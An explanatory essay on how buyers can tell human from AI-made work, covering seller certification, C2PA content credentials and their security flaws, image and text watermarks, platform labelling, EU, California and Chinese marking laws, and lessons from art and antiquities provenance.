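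Penguin Random House and other publishers now run detectors themselves. In theory, this helps the market less than seals that sellers buy. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) finds that certification reveals more to the market when sellers pay for it than when buyers do. Buyers can draw conclusions from a missing seal, whereas a publisher's private test informs only the publisher. This finding is less useful for books, because the seals on offer mostly don't involve a test.

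Publishers can also put the risk on the author. Many book contracts already include a warranty that the work is original, which undisclosed AI text may breach, according to the Authors Guild's *AG Updates AI Best Practices for Writers*. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use. Whether such clauses deter cheating also depends on the remedy. If a writer who passes off a machine article only has to return the $100, cheating still pays better than selling the article openly for $20, unless the magazine catches at least 80% of such articles. A contract can also assign the loss without establishing who wrote the text, so the parties may still dispute that.

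An identity check proves only that an account belongs to a real person. It can't show who wrote the words, but it makes other rules enforceable. The Guild limits each author to ten titles a year without special permission. That limit would have little effect if one person could register under many names. It would seriously hinder Coral Hart, who, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), has published 370 AI-written novels since 2025 and advises others to keep quiet about it.

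Identity checks could also make it affordable to certify cheap goods. Suppose a certifier verifies each seller of $3 articles once, for $2, and then tests one article in 20 with a detector that catches 90% of machine work. At 38 cents a test, checking costs about 2 cents an article. A machine seller would sell about 22 articles before being caught and banned for life, and would gain about $53. An honest seller of 100 articles a year would face five tests. If each test had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting human work, that seller would have about a 5% chance of a mistaken ban each year, so the scheme would need an appeal process. It would also fail if a cheat could borrow another person's identity for less than $53.

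## What can credentials and watermarks prove about a file?

Cameras and AI systems can record a file's origin when they make it, whereas a detector or human reviewer has to infer the origin from the finished work. The camera or AI system can attach a content credential, which is signed data about how the file was made, or embed a watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels, sound or wording that software can later detect. These marks are good evidence that a particular device or AI system handled a file, but poor evidence that no AI system was involved.

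### One photograph, from camera to reader

Most credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a diseased pear tree for the gardening magazine, using a camera that supports the standard.

The camera records a few statements about the picture, such as the camera's model and the time. It then computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's bytes. Changing a single byte changes the code, so the hash ties the statements to this exact picture. The camera puts the statements and the hash into a record called a manifest and signs it with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the camera's maker, and an outside timestamping service can confirm when the camera signed.

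At home the photographer crops the picture, which changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches. If the editing program supports the standard, it writes a second manifest that lists the crop, includes a new hash and carries the program's signature. It keeps the camera's manifest as the earlier part of the history. If a later program doesn't support the standard, the chain breaks because the old credential either disappears or no longer matches the picture.

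A reader can then open the published picture in a checking tool. The tool recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. For example, when OpenAI's developer tool finds a valid credential on an AI image, it returns the word "trusted", the issuer's name, the model and the time.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the credential's statements, and that nobody has since changed the part of the file that the hash covers. It doesn't prove that the statements are true. A credential claiming a human maker can be valid even when an AI model generated the pixels (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*).

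The magazine's editor therefore learns that a certain kind of camera photographed the pear tree. The signature doesn't show that the tree grew in the place named in the caption, that the photographer owns the picture, or that disease, rather than deliberate burning, turned the leaves brown.

A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. Developers raised this objection to the signing feature Apple launched in September 2026, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to address it by checking whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat image. This makes it harder to pass off an AI picture as a photograph, but doesn't rule out a staged scene.

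Apple provides a reference image instead of a list of edits. In the iPhone 18 Pro's "Reference" mode, the sensor signs the data it records, and Apple's servers develop that data into an image that nobody can alter. The photographer can edit the main picture freely, and a buyer can compare the two. The buyer has to trust Apple rather than the C2PA's list of signers.

Signed photographs are most useful for defending real pictures. A photographer who can produce a signed original has a good reply to a politician who claims that the picture is AI-generated. Sam Gregory's human rights organisation, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy capture about 15 years ago, partly because people were calling real footage from Syria fake. Gregory (2026) welcomes Apple's feature for that reason in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, though he thinks it leaves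 some questions unanswered.

### Weaknesses in the signing system

A signature's reliability depends on the system around it. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), including one co-author from the US National Security Agency, report an independent security analysis of the C2PA standard. C2PA's two security claims are that checking tools can detect tampering with the credential and that they can detect changes to the protected part of the file. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that versions 2.2 to 2.4 achieve neither.

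Signing keys can be stolen or misused. The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could put a valid signature on an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, although Golaszewski and colleagues argue that tools could check without revealing what people are looking at.

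Golaszewski and colleagues also found that someone could replace the timestamp on a signed file without any tool detecting the change. Some information sits outside the part of the file that the signature protects. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the location there, so someone could change where a picture was supposedly taken and its signature would remain valid. An editor checking whether a photograph shows last week's flood or an older one depends on these details.

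Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the credential check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A buyer who wants to resell a picture after ten years would need a credential that lasts much longer.

The C2PA certifies products that follow its standard, but it relies mostly on what their makers report and doesn't examine the source code. This makes certification more like the Authors Guild's signed declaration than a baseball card grader's inspection. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of the changes they suggested, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none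 of their remaining concerns.

These flaws matter less for a $100 picture of a pear tree than for evidence in a trial, because few sellers would go to the trouble of forgery for so little money. But this holds only while forgery is difficult, and software could make it easy for everyone at once.

### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive when the credential is lost. Meta's Pixel Seal, which Nemecek and colleagues tested, slightly alters an image's pixels to carry a 256-bit code. The detector reads 256 bits from a picture and counts how many match the code.

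An unmarked picture should match about half of the 256 watermark bits by luck. In the tests, 500 unmarked pictures matched 50.2% of the bits on average, and marked ones matched 99.9%. A picture counted as marked if at least 192 bits (75%) matched. If the bits from an unmarked picture behave like coin tosses, the odds of it reaching that threshold are less than one in a trillion. After compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot, every marked picture still matched at least 90% of the bits.

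A watermark match is therefore much stronger evidence than a detector's estimate that a picture is artificial, but it isn't conclusive. Researchers have removed watermarks and copied them from one picture to another, so a dishonest person could in principle put an AI watermark on a genuine photograph.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to influence the choice of words, whereas an image watermark can adjust pixels. OpenAI's system, textGrain, does this as the model writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). textGrain prepares several adjusted sets of these probabilities, which average out to the originals, and uses a secret key to select one. A detector with the same key can check whether a passage follows the resulting pattern more often than chance would explain.

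A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose the key favours half the possible tokens at each step, and a marked text uses favoured tokens 60% of the time instead of 50%. The detector sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags at most about 1% of unmarked passages:

| Length of passage | Favoured tokens needed for a flag | Chance of finding the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 34 | 16% |
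| 200 tokens | 117 | 69% |
| 400 tokens | 224 | 95% |

OpenAI's real figures follow a similar pattern. At a 1% false alarm rate, textGrain's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (about 150 English words) about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. In a test across the 24 official languages of the European Union, detection ranged from 42% for Romanian to 69% for Spanish, before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages with lower detection rates.

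The watermark works only where a sentence could acceptably continue in more than one way. Android Authority repeats Anthropic's example of a sentence that names Newton's most famous work and has reached the word "Principia". The only correct next word is "Mathematica", so that word cannot carry the watermark. Mathematics, code and exact quotations therefore carry little or no signal. Rewriting can also remove the watermark. According to Rijo's title, detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed.

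For plain, unedited text, the best detectors in Desai and colleagues' tests seem to do better, though those tests used different texts from OpenAI's. With a watermark, however, a false alarm happens when a passage matches a secret pattern by luck, so honest writers who use formulaic prose or English as a second language should be at no greater risk than anyone else.

An editor would also have to check with each AI company separately, because each uses its own watermark pattern and detector. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human articles, about 5% of human articles would get at least one flag. A study published by the European Commission (2026) evaluates text-marking techniques partly on whether one approach to detection could work for every provider.

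A correct match still doesn't identify the author. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that a text may carry the mark because someone used Claude to proofread, translate or summarise it. If a French orchard owner writes an article on pears and has Claude translate it, the whole English version may carry a watermark, although every idea in it is hers. According to Android Authority, proofreading leaves the pattern only in the corrections, so a lightly corrected article will probably go undetected. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) still lists proofreading among the uses that can trigger a match.

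### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Credentials and watermarks can contradict each other because tools check them separately. Nemecek and colleagues gave 500 AI images both a watermark that identified them as AI-generated and a valid credential that mentioned only an edit. A public checking tool showed the credential's claim that a person had edited the picture, but didn't mention AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the researchers' certificate.

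The picture's signature was valid, but the signed statement left out the most important fact, that an AI system made the picture. The standard doesn't require a signer to declare this, and the tool didn't check the pixels. Golaszewski and colleagues found a different problem, cases where the system accepts a bad signature.

When Nemecek and colleagues checked the credential and the watermark together, they classified all 3,500 test images correctly. They controlled both marks and used only one, very robust, kind of watermark, so results on ordinary files would be worse. A weaker watermark might disappear, leaving nothing to contradict a misleading credential. Still, a joint check takes little effort, and a buyer who finds a conflict between the two has a good reason to ask the seller about it.

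### Fingerprints and logs

An AI company can also keep a record of its output instead of marking it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from how a picture looks or a recording sounds. Unlike a hash of the file's bytes, it barely changes when someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format. A company that stores a fingerprint of everything it generates can later check whether a file matches one, even if the file has lost its credential. Different files sometimes share a fingerprint, and people can create such matches on purpose.

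Logs can go further by linking each output to the account that requested it, which would let an investigator trace a fake. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that logs raise privacy concerns, need the cooperation of companies in different countries, and don't cover people who run open-source models on their own computers. The watermarks from OpenAI and Anthropic contain nothing about the user, which avoids the privacy problem but means they can't show who asked for the text.

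| Type of work | Credential | Watermark | Fingerprint or log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Detailed, but a screenshot removes it | Survives ordinary compression and cropping | Finds altered copies of recorded images |
| Audio | OpenAI doesn't use it | OpenAI's checks work best on clips of 10 to 60 seconds | Finds altered copies of recorded clips |
| Video | Available, but Sony's service covers only still pictures | Google marks AI video | Finds altered copies of recorded clips |
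| Text | Works only while the text stays in a file such as a PDF | Weak in short, factual or rewritten passages | A provider could search past output, at a cost to privacy |

### Who marks files, and who can check them

Leica launched the first camera with content credentials in 2023, according to a post by Santiago Lyon that Nemecek and colleagues cite. Nikon, Sony and Google have since added them to some models, and Sony has opened its verification service to individual photographers as well as news organisations, Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. The C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

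Membership is a poor guide to how many photographs carry a credential. Apple's feature works only on its most expensive new phones, which start at $1,199, and only if the user turns it on. Apple (2026) adds that it isn't available in China at launch, and that people in the EU can view reference images but not capture them. Most photographers probably still own equipment that doesn't sign photographs. A buyer can't tell an honest photographer with an older camera from a cheat, just as honest writers who had thrown away their drafts looked the same as writers who were hiding them.

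AI companies have moved faster, partly because the EU now requires marks:

| Company | What it marks | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images (credential and watermark), audio (watermark), PDFs (credential), ChatGPT text in the EU (watermark) | Anyone for images, audio and PDFs; approved researchers for text |
| Anthropic | Text from supported models worldwide (watermark), files such as PNGs (credential) | Anyone for files; eligible organisations for text |
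| Google | Images, video and text (watermark) | Google is adding checks to Search, Gemini and Chrome |

Businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models can turn on text watermarks, which are off by default. Google says it has put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*.

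The gardening magazine could upload a suspicious photograph to OpenAI's public tool today. Checking an article would be harder. Anthropic accepts applications for its text detector from media organisations, but OpenAI's text detector is for research, academic and similar institutions. Anthropic's free web page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads only the credentials on files, not text.

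### What happens to marks on social media

A mark can help a reader only if the website keeps it or displays a label. Nine platforms, including Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, told users they rely on embedded marks to find AI content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal an AI label on human-made work.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded content from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. All of it carried standard marks, but the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads and commonly stripped the marks from the files. The researchers also had experts review 500 public posts on subjects such as elections and health. The platforms had labelled 33% of the posts the experts identified as deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes that viewers could take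 for genuine. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

That is still probably an improvement. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a test by the publication Indicator, also from 2026, in which YouTube labelled about half of the AI uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The two tests used different AI tools, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. *Unspectacular Feed* notes that LinkedIn displays the credentials it finds, which gives viewers more information than a one-word label.

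Stripping also hurts honest photographers, whose proof of capture disappears as soon as they post their pictures. A buyer who gets the original file from the photographer avoids this problem, so credentials are more useful to a magazine that commissions pictures than to one that finds them on Instagram.

### What a missing mark means

Suppose 30% of the pictures on a platform are AI-made, and the platform labels 61% of those and none of the human-made ones. Of every 1,000 pictures, 117 are unlabelled AI pictures and 700 are human-made, so an unlabelled picture has about a 14% chance of being AI-made, down from 30%. If the platform labels only 33% of the AI pictures, the chance is 22%, and a missing label is very weak evidence that a person made the picture. It would be good evidence only if the platform labelled nearly all AI pictures. If it labelled 95% of them, the chance would be about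 2%.

Real files are less likely to carry a mark than the ones in the first test, because Rijsbosch and colleagues chose tools that add marks. In an earlier audit by some of the same researchers, which Nemecek and colleagues cite, only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company's public tool gives no definite verdict when it finds no mark. The tool's help page lists several innocent reasons for a missing mark, such as a file conversion or a model or product that never added one.

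Better coverage would reduce this problem for photographs, because a camera can sign a record of the light that reached its sensor. Writing has no equivalent, since even an edit log can't rule out copying. A writer can also ask a chatbot for an argument and reword it entirely, which leaves no watermark because the chatbot chose none of the words. Even if every AI company marked every sentence perfectly, the marks couldn't show that a person had thought of the pruning advice alone, and a credential saying so would only be a signed claim.

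### Labels that authors write themselves

Some web developers want a standard way to make that promise without a signature. W3C, which develops many of the web's technical standards, hosts a group to discuss one. According to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, labels would range from entirely human-authored, through AI-assisted and AI-authored with human review, to fully automatic. The group's proposals don't necessarily represent W3C's views, and according to the blog shkspr.mobi, there has been little public progress.

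In January 2026, David Weekly, one of the group's chairs, proposed letting authors label individual parts of a page. The code for a section that a person wrote would include `ai-disclosure="none"`. A newspaper could use that value for a reporter's investigation and a different one for the automatic summary next to it, and a browser or search engine could read both.

A publisher's own label about AI use can't be verified from the label alone, because anyone can type the word "none". As with other voluntary labels, an admission of AI use is easier to believe than a denial. The label could help honest publishers explain pages that combine human and AI work. Lying would be risky for a publisher with a reputation to lose, but an anonymous website would risk almost nothing.

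In a reply to Weekly's proposal, Fabien Gandon of the French research institute Inria asked what incentive publishers would have to use the label, apart from EU regulation. Experiments with AI labels suggest that disclosing AI use slightly lowers readers' opinion of a work, so publishers would most like to display the label "none", which a dishonest publisher can easily copy.

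## What do art and antiquities imply for AI provenance rules?

Since August 2026, EU law has required many companies to disclose machine work, whether or not readers reward them for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text the systems produce. Professional users of those systems must visibly label deepfakes and any AI text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that an amending regulation gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. That period is now over.

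California and China have their own rules:

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, since August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Mark audio, images, video and text, and make the marks detectable | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, since August 2026 | Professional users of generative AI | Label deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest | The same |
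| California, since August 2026 | Providers of image, video and audio generators | Embed a hidden record of the provider, system, time and a unique identifier, and offer a free checking tool | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation |
| California, from January 2027 | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Show and preserve data about a file's origin | The same |
| California, from January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed a record of the device by default in new products | The same |
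| China, since September 2025 | Providers, platforms and users | Add visible labels and hidden metadata, check uploads for them, and declare AI content when posting it | Set by existing laws |

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment enacted on 30 September 2026 removed that threshold and a duty to offer users a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). California's marking rules don't cover text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which do cover text and also forbid people to maliciously remove or forge labels.

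Companies can show that they comply with the EU's rules by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code calls for at least two layers of marking where necessary, because no single technique meets all the EU AI Act's requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) identifies the layers as signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text can carry only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or xAI. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show that they comply in some other way.

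The exceptions cover much of what information markets sell. According to Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines, AI novels and poems are exempt from the labelling duty. A magazine can also publish an AI-written article without a label if a competent person has checked its substance, including the facts, and someone takes legal responsibility for it. A freelancer who emails a machine-written article to an editor hasn't published it, because the guidelines treat private correspondence as unpublished. The text may contain a watermark, but the labelling rule doesn't require the freelancer to tell the editor buying the article that a machine wrote it.

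### Marks that sellers want to lose

These laws require companies to mark machine work, but none of them certifies human work. California's rule for cameras comes closest, but a camera can also photograph a machine-made image on a screen. In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) says that the marks concern how content was made, and that providers shouldn't process information about its creator to mark it. Providers also don't have to keep a full history of the file. An EU mark therefore contains much less information than what an art dealer would call provenance.

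The owner of a documented Rubens also has an incentive to keep its papers, because they raise its price, while someone passing off machine work as human gains by removing the mark. The art trade is therefore a better guide to voluntary records of human work than to compulsory marks on machine work. From January 2027, California will forbid large platforms to knowingly strip origin data, while the Commission's guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve it.

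### A cut-off date

The antiquities trade's 1970 test had little effect until museums adopted it and courts began to punish dealers. AI law already has a weak cut-off date of its own. The Commission says content generated before 2 August 2026 does not need a label, so a publisher caught with an unlabelled deepfake can claim it was made earlier.

A date before AI tools were common would be more useful to buyers of writing than a pre-1970 record is to buyers of antiquities. Reimers and Waldfogel found almost no AI text in new e-books before 2022, and researchers who test detectors use older writing as their sample of human work. An article printed in 2015 is almost certainly human work, because no chatbot could produce a good article then. A pre-1970 record is weaker evidence that a vase is lawful, because looters were already digging before 1970.

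A text can be easier to date than a vase. If a library holds a 2015 magazine containing an article, the article's text dates from 2015 or earlier, whichever copy a buyer has. The date stored in a file isn't proof, because anyone can change it. Buyers would need a date from a library, a web archive or a timestamping service.

Such a rule would help a photo agency with 10,000 old pictures, or a publisher selling its back issues as training data, but it can't help anyone sell new work. Any antiquity could have a record from before 1970, but an article that a person writes tomorrow can't have one from before 2022. The right cutoff date also differs by medium, since convincing AI video arrived well after convincing AI text.

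### Work with no record

Museums that follow the 1970 test normally refuse antiquities with no early record, while auction houses sell undocumented paintings at lower prices. Refusing these antiquities hurts honest heirs but avoids rewarding looters.

Buyers have less reason to refuse articles and pictures of unknown origin than to refuse such antiquities, because machine-made work is legal. A museum that buys a looted vase may have to return it and may have helped pay for the destruction of a site. A magazine that unknowingly buys a machine-written article has usually just paid too much, though it may also lack the exclusive rights it wanted.

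Refusal would also be a mistake wherever most unmarked work is human. If 30% of the pictures on a platform are AI-made and the platform labels 61% of those, a rule that treated every unlabelled picture as machine work would be wrong about six times in seven. If 90% of the pictures were AI-made, the same rule would be right about 78% of the time. A single legal presumption can't suit both platforms, so "origin unknown" is a better default, and buyers can decide what such work is worth to them.

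A scandal could still suddenly cut what buyers pay honest photographers who have no records, as forgery scandals cut the prices of undocumented paintings. Unlike heirs, photographers can start keeping records with their next picture. That doesn't help with pictures they have already taken, and few stock photographs earn enough to justify reconstructing their history.

### Grades in place of yes or no

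Art buyers can price doubtful works because auction catalogues grade the attribution. "Attributed to" indicates how sure the auction house is, and "studio of" indicates how much the master did. AI labels mostly separate certainty from the extent of the contribution. Under China's rules, the label depends on the strength of the evidence. A platform tells viewers that a file is AI-generated if it finds the hidden metadata, that it may be AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, and that it is suspected to be AI-generated if the platform has only detected traces of AI generation.

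The EU's optional icons instead show how much the machine contributed. According to Orrick, "AI generated" is for work with no human-created elements apart from the prompt, and "AI modified" is for human work partly changed with AI. In user tests, icons with those words were significantly clearer than icons without them. The machine-readable mark is cruder, because under the Commission's guidelines any mixture of human and machine material counts as synthetic once the AI's part goes beyond standard editing. Spelling corrections and translation are exempt, but a rewrite that changes an article's style, structure and meaning is not.

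The middle grade, "AI modified", is broad. It would probably cover both the pear article that a chatbot wrote up from an orchard owner's dictated notes and a finished article in which a chatbot had rewritten one section. Finer grades may not help much. Art buyers paid about the same for "attributed to" and "studio of", although the terms mean quite different things, and detectors often can't tell a polished draft from a machine-written one. Probably no one can check more than two or three grades.

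Auction houses also have a reason to choose their terms carefully, since they may have to refund the buyer if a firm attribution proves false. A freelancer who picks the most flattering AI grade usually risks much less.

### Who pays when a claim is false

In the art and antiquities markets, liability worked best when it fell on someone who profited from the sale, such as an auction house. Lawsuits helped close the independent boards that authenticated art, which earned little from accurate judgments. An AI rule that made independent checkers pay for every mistake would probably drive them out too.

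The new laws penalise companies that fail to mark machine work, but they don't compensate buyers. Morgan Lewis notes that only public authorities can sue under California's Act, so a customer who has paid for a falsely described picture has no claim under it. Article 50 doesn't entitle buyers to a refund either. The editor who pays $100 for a machine-written article that the writer claimed was human work has to rely on the contract or on ordinary fraud law.

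A marketplace could offer refunds itself. Suppose it sells 10,000 articles at $100 each, 5% of them are undisclosed machine work, and buyers can prove it in one case out of ten. The marketplace refunds 50 buyers, which costs $5,000, or 50 cents an article. The guarantee costs little because so few deceived buyers can prove their case, and the other 450 get nothing. Art buyers are better able to prove a forgery, since a laboratory can test the paint years after a sale.

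Orrick notes that the EU's editorial exception requires the responsible person or organisation to be publicly identifiable, that a spelling check doesn't count as review, and that a substantial change by AI after the review can void the exception. These conditions protect readers who want accurate advice, but readers who care whether a person wrote the text still don't find out.

Of the measures used against the illicit antiquities trade, prosecution is the hardest to repeat for machine work. Courts could jail Frederick Schultz because the antiquities he sold were stolen property, whereas selling machine work is a crime only if the seller also commits fraud. A few convictions affected the wider antiquities market because buyers worried about whether the next buyer would accept a piece. Buyers of stock photographs seldom resell them, so convictions wouldn't spread through that market in the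 same way.

### Forged records

When provenance documents raise an object's price, people forge them, as Schultz did when he aged his labels with tea. A genuine record can also mislead. Giacomo Medici gave looted objects real auction records by consigning them and buying them back. Similarly, a seller can get a genuine signature for an AI picture by photographing it on a screen with a camera that signs its files.

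Records are hardest to fake when the seller doesn't control them, as with a grader's online register of baseball cards. An AI company's log of its output or a magazine's archive of submissions could serve the same purpose for files. But a graded card's sealed case also ties the serial number to that card, while a file's number can be copied into another file's metadata. The copied number would mislead buyers unless the log also held a hash or fingerprint of the original file.

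The comparison fails on scale. Aging a label with tea takes an afternoon and helps sell one object, whereas a stolen signing key can authenticate a million files in a day. The issuer can later revoke the key, which no one could do with Schultz's labels, but this helps only if verification tools check for revocation.

### What a $10 check is worth

Suppose that one item in five isn't what the seller claims, that a false one is worth a fifth of its price, and that a $10 check catches 90% of them and never wrongly rejects a genuine one. The check then saves the buyer an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 14.4% of the price:

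| | $50,000 painting | $500 report | $5 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check as a share of the price | 0.02% | 2% | 200% |
| Average saving if one item in five is false | $7,200 | $72 | $0.72 |
| Average saving if one in 50 is false | $720 | $7.20 | $0.07 |

No $10 check can authenticate a painting, but the buyer could spend thousands on experts and still come out ahead. A $10 check on the report is worthwhile if at least one in 36 such reports is false. Even if one in five is false, checking is worth at most $72, which buys less than half an hour of a $150-an-hour expert's time. The article can never justify a $10 check. If one in five such articles is false, it could justify a software check at 3 to 38 cents, and if one in 50 is false, only the cheapest software.

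Detection tools take time to use even when they are free. IP STARS points out that the EU's draft guidelines didn't require marks that people can perceive, so it is unclear how often anyone checks. If uploading a file takes a minute and the buyer's time is worth $30 an hour, one upload costs 50 cents, and trying five companies' tools costs $2.50, half the price of the article. The Code asks signatories to make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027, so a single automatic check might replace the five uploads.

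Because digital works can be copied, the cost of a provenance check can be split among many buyers. A painting has one owner at a time, but a $5 e-book that sells 250 copies could spread a $10 check over all of them at 4 cents each. Buyers benefit only if the result stays attached to the file and many people want the work. An article commissioned by one small website has a single buyer, so the cost can't be split.

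### Records kept by account or publisher

For cheap work, checking the seller makes more sense than checking each article. A $10 check on a writer who sells 200 articles costs 5 cents per article. If it keeps out as much false work as checking every article would, it pays for itself after 14 articles at the one-in-five rate.

A marketplace that already checks identities and tests a random sample of articles could also ask sellers to state how much AI contributed to each work. It could then store each statement with the date and a hash of the file. A publisher could do the same for its authors.

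China's rules already require a limited provenance record for some AI-generated files. A provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must log who received the file and keep the log for at least six months. That minimum is short compared with an auction house's five-year guarantee, and looted antiquities can take decades to come to light.

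The first objection concerns privacy. The California Legislature's analysis of the September amendment says users must be warned that personal information embedded in a file can't be retracted from copies already in circulation. The marketplace should therefore keep account records private, as an auction house does with a consignor's name, and show buyers only that the account is verified and how its past work fared. But this discretion can also hide wrongdoing, as it did in the antiquities trade, where the phrase "from an old European collection" protected smugglers as well as private families. The marketplace's files could also leak, or a court could demand them, which is a serious risk for someone who writes about corruption under a pen name.

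Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, a complaint small antiquities dealers also make about their paperwork. Because California dropped its user threshold, a student who puts an image generator online now has the same marking duties as OpenAI, and a single violation lasting 30 days could cost $150,000. The California law does let providers use someone else's verification tool, and EU regulators can consider a small company's size when setting a fine. About half the Code's signatories at the end of July were small, young companies, so the requirements didn't deter all of them, though signing costs much less than complying.

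Account records would also favour people who are already established, since a new writer has no history to show, much like an heir with an undocumented vase. The EU's editorial exception has a similar bias. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that media companies can rely on their existing review procedures. Other signatories must set up a policy and, according to Orrick, publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility. A gardener who blogs anonymously about pesticide safety with a chatbot's help must therefore give up some anonymity or label the posts.

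Marketplaces could soften this by letting newcomers sell a few works at a time while they build up a history, and by letting sellers take their history elsewhere. But a portable history would be worth stealing or buying, and some eBay sellers have built up good ratings on cheap items to cheat on expensive ones. Account records also can't do much about people who sell once and never return. A buyer can still afford to check a stranger's $500 report, but would have to treat a stranger's $5 article as of unknown origin and pay accordingly.
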